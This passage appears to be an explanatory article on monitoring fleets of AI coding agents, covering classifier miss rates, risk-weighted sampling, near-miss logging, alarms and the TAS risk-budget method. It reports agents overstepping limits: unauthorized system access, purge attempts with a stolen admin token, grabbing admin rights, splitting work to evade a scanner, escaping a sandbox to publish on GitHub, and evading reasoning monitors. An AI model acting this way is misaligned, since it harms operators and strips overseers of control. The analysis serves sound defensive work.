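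The third row is probably the most relevant to accidents like the July deletions, but with only 52 cases, the miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

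The stress test focused on that kind of ambiguity, so its 81% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. Another AI model labeled the actions, with some human verification. Still, the range shows that a single recall number can't describe a detector, because recall depends on which dangerous actions the agents attempt.

Auto mode also seems to do better than inattentive people in real use. Anthropic examined sessions its safety systems had already flagged. Unrequested harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

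A false block usually adds one retry, since the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way. The classifier also uses extra computation on every call it checks.

### Sampling the other calls

The other 995,000 calls run without this check, but suppose the company can inspect 1,000 of them afterward each month. Of these calls, 10,000 could each do up to $10,000 of damage, and the rest could each do up to $10. A uniform random sample would include only about ten of the riskier calls.

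The company could instead make each call's chance of inspection, *π*, proportional to its possible harm, *s*:

*π* = 1,000 × *s*/(the sum of *s* over all remaining calls).

The possible harms add up to about $110 million, so each riskier call has a 9.1% chance of inspection, and each other call has about a 1 in 11,000 chance. The sample now includes about 910 of the riskier calls. To estimate the month's total harm, the company divides the harm found in each inspected call by that call's *π* and adds up the results. Dividing by *π* corrects for the uneven selection, as in importance sampling.

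Suppose 20 of the riskier calls each did $10,000 of damage that nobody noticed. A uniform sample would miss all 20 in 98% of months, while the weighted sample, which costs the same, would miss them all in 15%.

The weighted sample is worse than a uniform one if the severity scores are wrong. A catastrophic call with a score of $10 would have a 1 in 11,000 chance of inspection, instead of about 1 in 1,000. If an inspector found it, the estimate of the month's harm would jump by about $55 billion. The company could limit both problems by choosing half of the inspections uniformly, which would give every call at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of inspection.

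Sampling can measure harm, but it is a poor way to catch a single event. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during outside security tests. Until then, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests ended. It has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

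### Records of stopped attempts

A blocked catastrophic action is still evidence about the agents, so the company should record it as a near miss. The record should include the action's target, the agent's permissions, what stopped it and how much the company would otherwise have lost.

A log of completed actions can leave out blocked attempts. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a test of coding agents in which a gate blocked destructive requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one of those steps, an agent tried seven times to use a purge command, with several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate's log recorded all seven attempts, but the log of completed actions recorded none, so anyone who read only the second log would have thought the step was clean.

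Three near misses inside Anthropic show how informative such records can be. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In another, when an upload failed, it tried to publish an internal report on a public site. In the third, it tried to get full administrative control when someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing.

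These records can feed the peaks-over-threshold fit described earlier, with the seven attempts at the purge command grouped as one near miss. An attempt that failed by chance should get the same score as if it had succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) lists among its low-severity incidents a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on one machine if the command hadn't timed out. That rating may be fair because only one machine was at risk, but the timeout shouldn't lower the score.

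Logging should also keep working when blocking is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled safety classifiers on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting also stopped the system from recording flagged conversations, so reviewers could find them later only by going back to the raw transcripts. These were chats, not agent actions, but an agent monitor with the same design would have the same weakness.

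Storing near misses is cheap, but pricing them takes somebody's time.

### Alarms on one event and on many

With good records, the company can learn that the update was dangerous without waiting for a $5 million loss. If the check stops 83% of catastrophic calls, the chance that it stops at least one in a month rises from 0.8% before the update to 56% after it. A single stopped catastrophic call is therefore strong evidence that something has changed, and should be enough for someone to pause the fleet and investigate.

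Smaller near misses are too common for a single-event alarm, so the company should watch their rate. The estimate from the fleet's log was about 5,000 potential losses a month above $70,000, or 167 a day. If they are independent, the daily count would exceed 206 by chance less than once a year. An alarm at that level would detect a rise of about a quarter within a day or so. If near misses come ten at a time, daily counts vary about three times as much, and the alarm would have to be set at about 290. An algorithm like SPOT can automatically update the level for the single-event alarm.

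Auto mode asks for human help after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total within a session. The limit of 20 works well for short sessions, but an agent that makes 5,000 calls with a 0.4% false-positive rate would average 20 false blocks and reach the limit about half the time. For long tasks, a limit on blocks per thousand calls would make more sense.

Divergence scores remain useful for detecting gradual or widespread changes, such as a supplier replacing the model behind the agents, and they need only ordinary logs. A high score is a good reason to repeat the safety tests and start collecting near misses again. It doesn't justify waking someone at night, because the fleet's harmless change of search tools scored far higher than the dangerous update.

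The company can learn more about what changed by counting flags in each category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received one or more low-severity flags in 13.62% of tasks, compared with 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, flags for searching for credentials became more common. The PocketOS deletion began when an agent found a token, so that increase could matter more than the overall improvement.

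### Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety

The checks so far judge calls one at a time. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, propose a method (TAS) that gives an agent's whole task a single budget for risk. Before each step, it works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the language model generates 200 possible outputs for it.
2. TAS gives each output a cost. Rules assign a base of 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 according to the apparent danger, then raise it for irreversible actions, outside recipients and personal data. A small language model also rates the risk, and TAS combines the two scores.
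3. It takes the worst 5% of the costs and averages them with a spectral risk measure, which gives higher costs more weight.
4. If the result is within the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and its actual cost comes out of the budget, which starts at 20.
5. If the result is over the budget, TAS rejects the action and has the agent try another. If three retries fail, it ends the task with a safe reply.

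The weights in step 3 increase so little that the worst output counts only 5% more than the mildest output in the worst 5%. In practice, the measure is almost the same as expected shortfall.

The main test used Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks on agents. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four language models:

| Attack | No defense | Best other defense | TAS |
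|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 76.9 | 63.9 | 45.2 |
| Malicious instructions in a tool's output | 48.6 | 46.0 | 29.7 |
| A backdoor trigger | 85.2 | 63.6 | 35.2 |

TAS was the best defense in all three rows, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. But between 30% and 45% of attacks still succeeded. (The paper's text gives an average improvement of 70% for the second type of attack, but these averages imply 39%.) On another benchmark, AgentDojo, TAS reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 3.9% on GPT-4o and from 6.8% to 1.4% on GPT-5.2. Agents with TAS used 2.34 times as much computation as agents with no defense.

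Pan and colleagues also tested what each part contributes. When they replaced the tail measure with a plain average, 79% of the attacks in the first row succeeded, about the same as with no defense. This is weaker evidence for the tail measure than it seems, because an average of all the costs is always lower than an average of the worst 5%, so the same budget of 20 would let more through. A fair comparison would have lowered the budget too. Removing the spectral weights raised the success rate to 62.5%. That is surprising because the weights are almost equal, so the test may have changed something else as well.

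None of these results measures harm, because an attack that leaks one address counts the same as one that empties a bank account. A separate chart shows that TAS reduces extreme risk costs, but those costs come from the same scorer that TAS uses to decide what to block, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The paper's "false positive rate" of 36.7% on AgentDojo is 100 minus the percentage of tasks completed, so it adds no independent evidence and includes tasks that the agent failed for reasons other than blocking.

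The rules measure severity only roughly. On their own, they assign 13.2 points (6 × 2.2) to an irreversible deletion with no other warning signs, whether it removes a temporary folder or a live database. Both deletions fit within a fresh budget, so stopping the database deletion would depend on the language model's rating. A simple search uses 0.4 points, so 50 harmless searches would use up the budget. The fleet's owner would need to base the points on what each agent can reach and set a budget that allows for the length of the task.

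With 200 outputs per action, TAS would almost certainly miss an outcome that occurs once in a million samples. This matters less than it might seem because, although only one in a million of the fleet's calls is catastrophic, nearly every possible outcome of a proposed call to delete the live database is bad.

### Harm in small steps

A shared budget is most useful when no single step is alarming. Suppose one of the fleet's agents sends customer data to the wrong address in 500 separate calls, each causing $10,000 of harm. Every call is far below the $70,000 threshold, but the company loses $5 million in total. None of this counts as a catastrophic action, because the term applies only to single actions and not to their combined harm.

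Running totals would catch this case. If the company added up possible harm by agent and by destination, the total for that address would reach $1 million after 100 calls. Long, legitimate jobs also move a lot of data, so the limit would have to depend on the task.

Totals don't help when the danger comes from how the steps combine. In 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, after a security scanner blocked the model, it rearranged its work so that no single piece would trigger the scanner. In another, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and published the results on GitHub.

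OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But the test covered only known failures. OpenAI also had to adjust the monitor because its first version interrupted people too often.

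Some actions do no harm themselves but make later ones more dangerous. In one of the GPT-6 Astra examples, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. A monitor that considers only immediate damage would give this a low score, even though every later mistake by the helper could now be worse. The score for a change in permissions should therefore depend on what the new permissions allow.

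There is also some evidence that agents can drift into harm after refusing it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run, the agent refused, repeatedly read the patient file, then tried to run code that would remove the record. The study used only four tasks and GPT-4o-era models. A check on individual calls could have caught the last step, the only one that would have done damage, but a monitor with access to the earlier refusal could have stepped in sooner.

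### What developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described, in different levels of detail, how they monitor their own agents. OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra, inside the company and by customers. The internal system pages people who can stop the work. The company says the external monitoring has a significant computing cost, so full coverage is expensive even for a large developer.

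Its most useful figures come from a simulation in which OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue 54,218 past coding tasks by its staff, with an AI model simulating the tools. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times at severity 3 or higher. It flagged neither at level 4, the level for broader misaligned plans. By the rule of three, each model's rate of level 4 flags could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks, which is far above the rates that matter for the fleet.

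The flags are the monitor's judgments, not confirmed harm, so even a small error rate could change the comparison. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 task in 2,000, each model would have about 27 false flags, leaving 7 real ones for Astra and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction would then be 85% instead of 53%. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap in flags remained when OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such signs.

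OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to try, can sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning. This is a serious problem for detecting subtle sabotage, such as deliberately poor research. It matters less for the fleet's catastrophe, because OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough to detect without the reasoning.

Anthropic checks some actions before they run and reviews others afterward. In August 2026, it said it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents. According to a blog post by ai.rud.is (2026) on the company's August risk report, the monitoring doesn't cover all agent use and there are simple ways to disable it. About half of the text from agents passes through a monitor that flags something at some point. A second stage removes false positives and leaves about 50 trajectories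 a week for people to read.

Reviewers can read fifty a week carefully. But if the second stage wrongly discards a real incident, they never see it, so the company also needs to inspect a random sample of what that stage discards.

Response times matter as much as coverage. OpenAI says in its account of its long-running model that the monitor can pause a session, but gives no figures for how quickly it does so or how long people take to respond. An alarm that takes ten minutes to reach someone could limit a day-long leak but couldn't have saved the PocketOS database.

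### When one incident is reportable

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents also have to set a severity threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk partly as a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. That dollar threshold is 200 times the fleet's $5 million catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act sets no dollar threshold for a serious incident, which it defines to include a death, serious harm to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Its reporting duties apply only to certain kinds of AI system, so they may not cover a fleet of coding agents.

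California's limit applies to a single incident. If one fault led agents to cause $100,000 of damage at each of 20,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion. Whether that exceeds the limit depends on whether regulators count it as one incident or 20,000.

Both laws mainly cover harm that has already happened. California's also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. But a company whose monitor stopped an accidental database deletion every day would not normally have to report any of them under either law, although other companies that use the same model could learn from those near misses.
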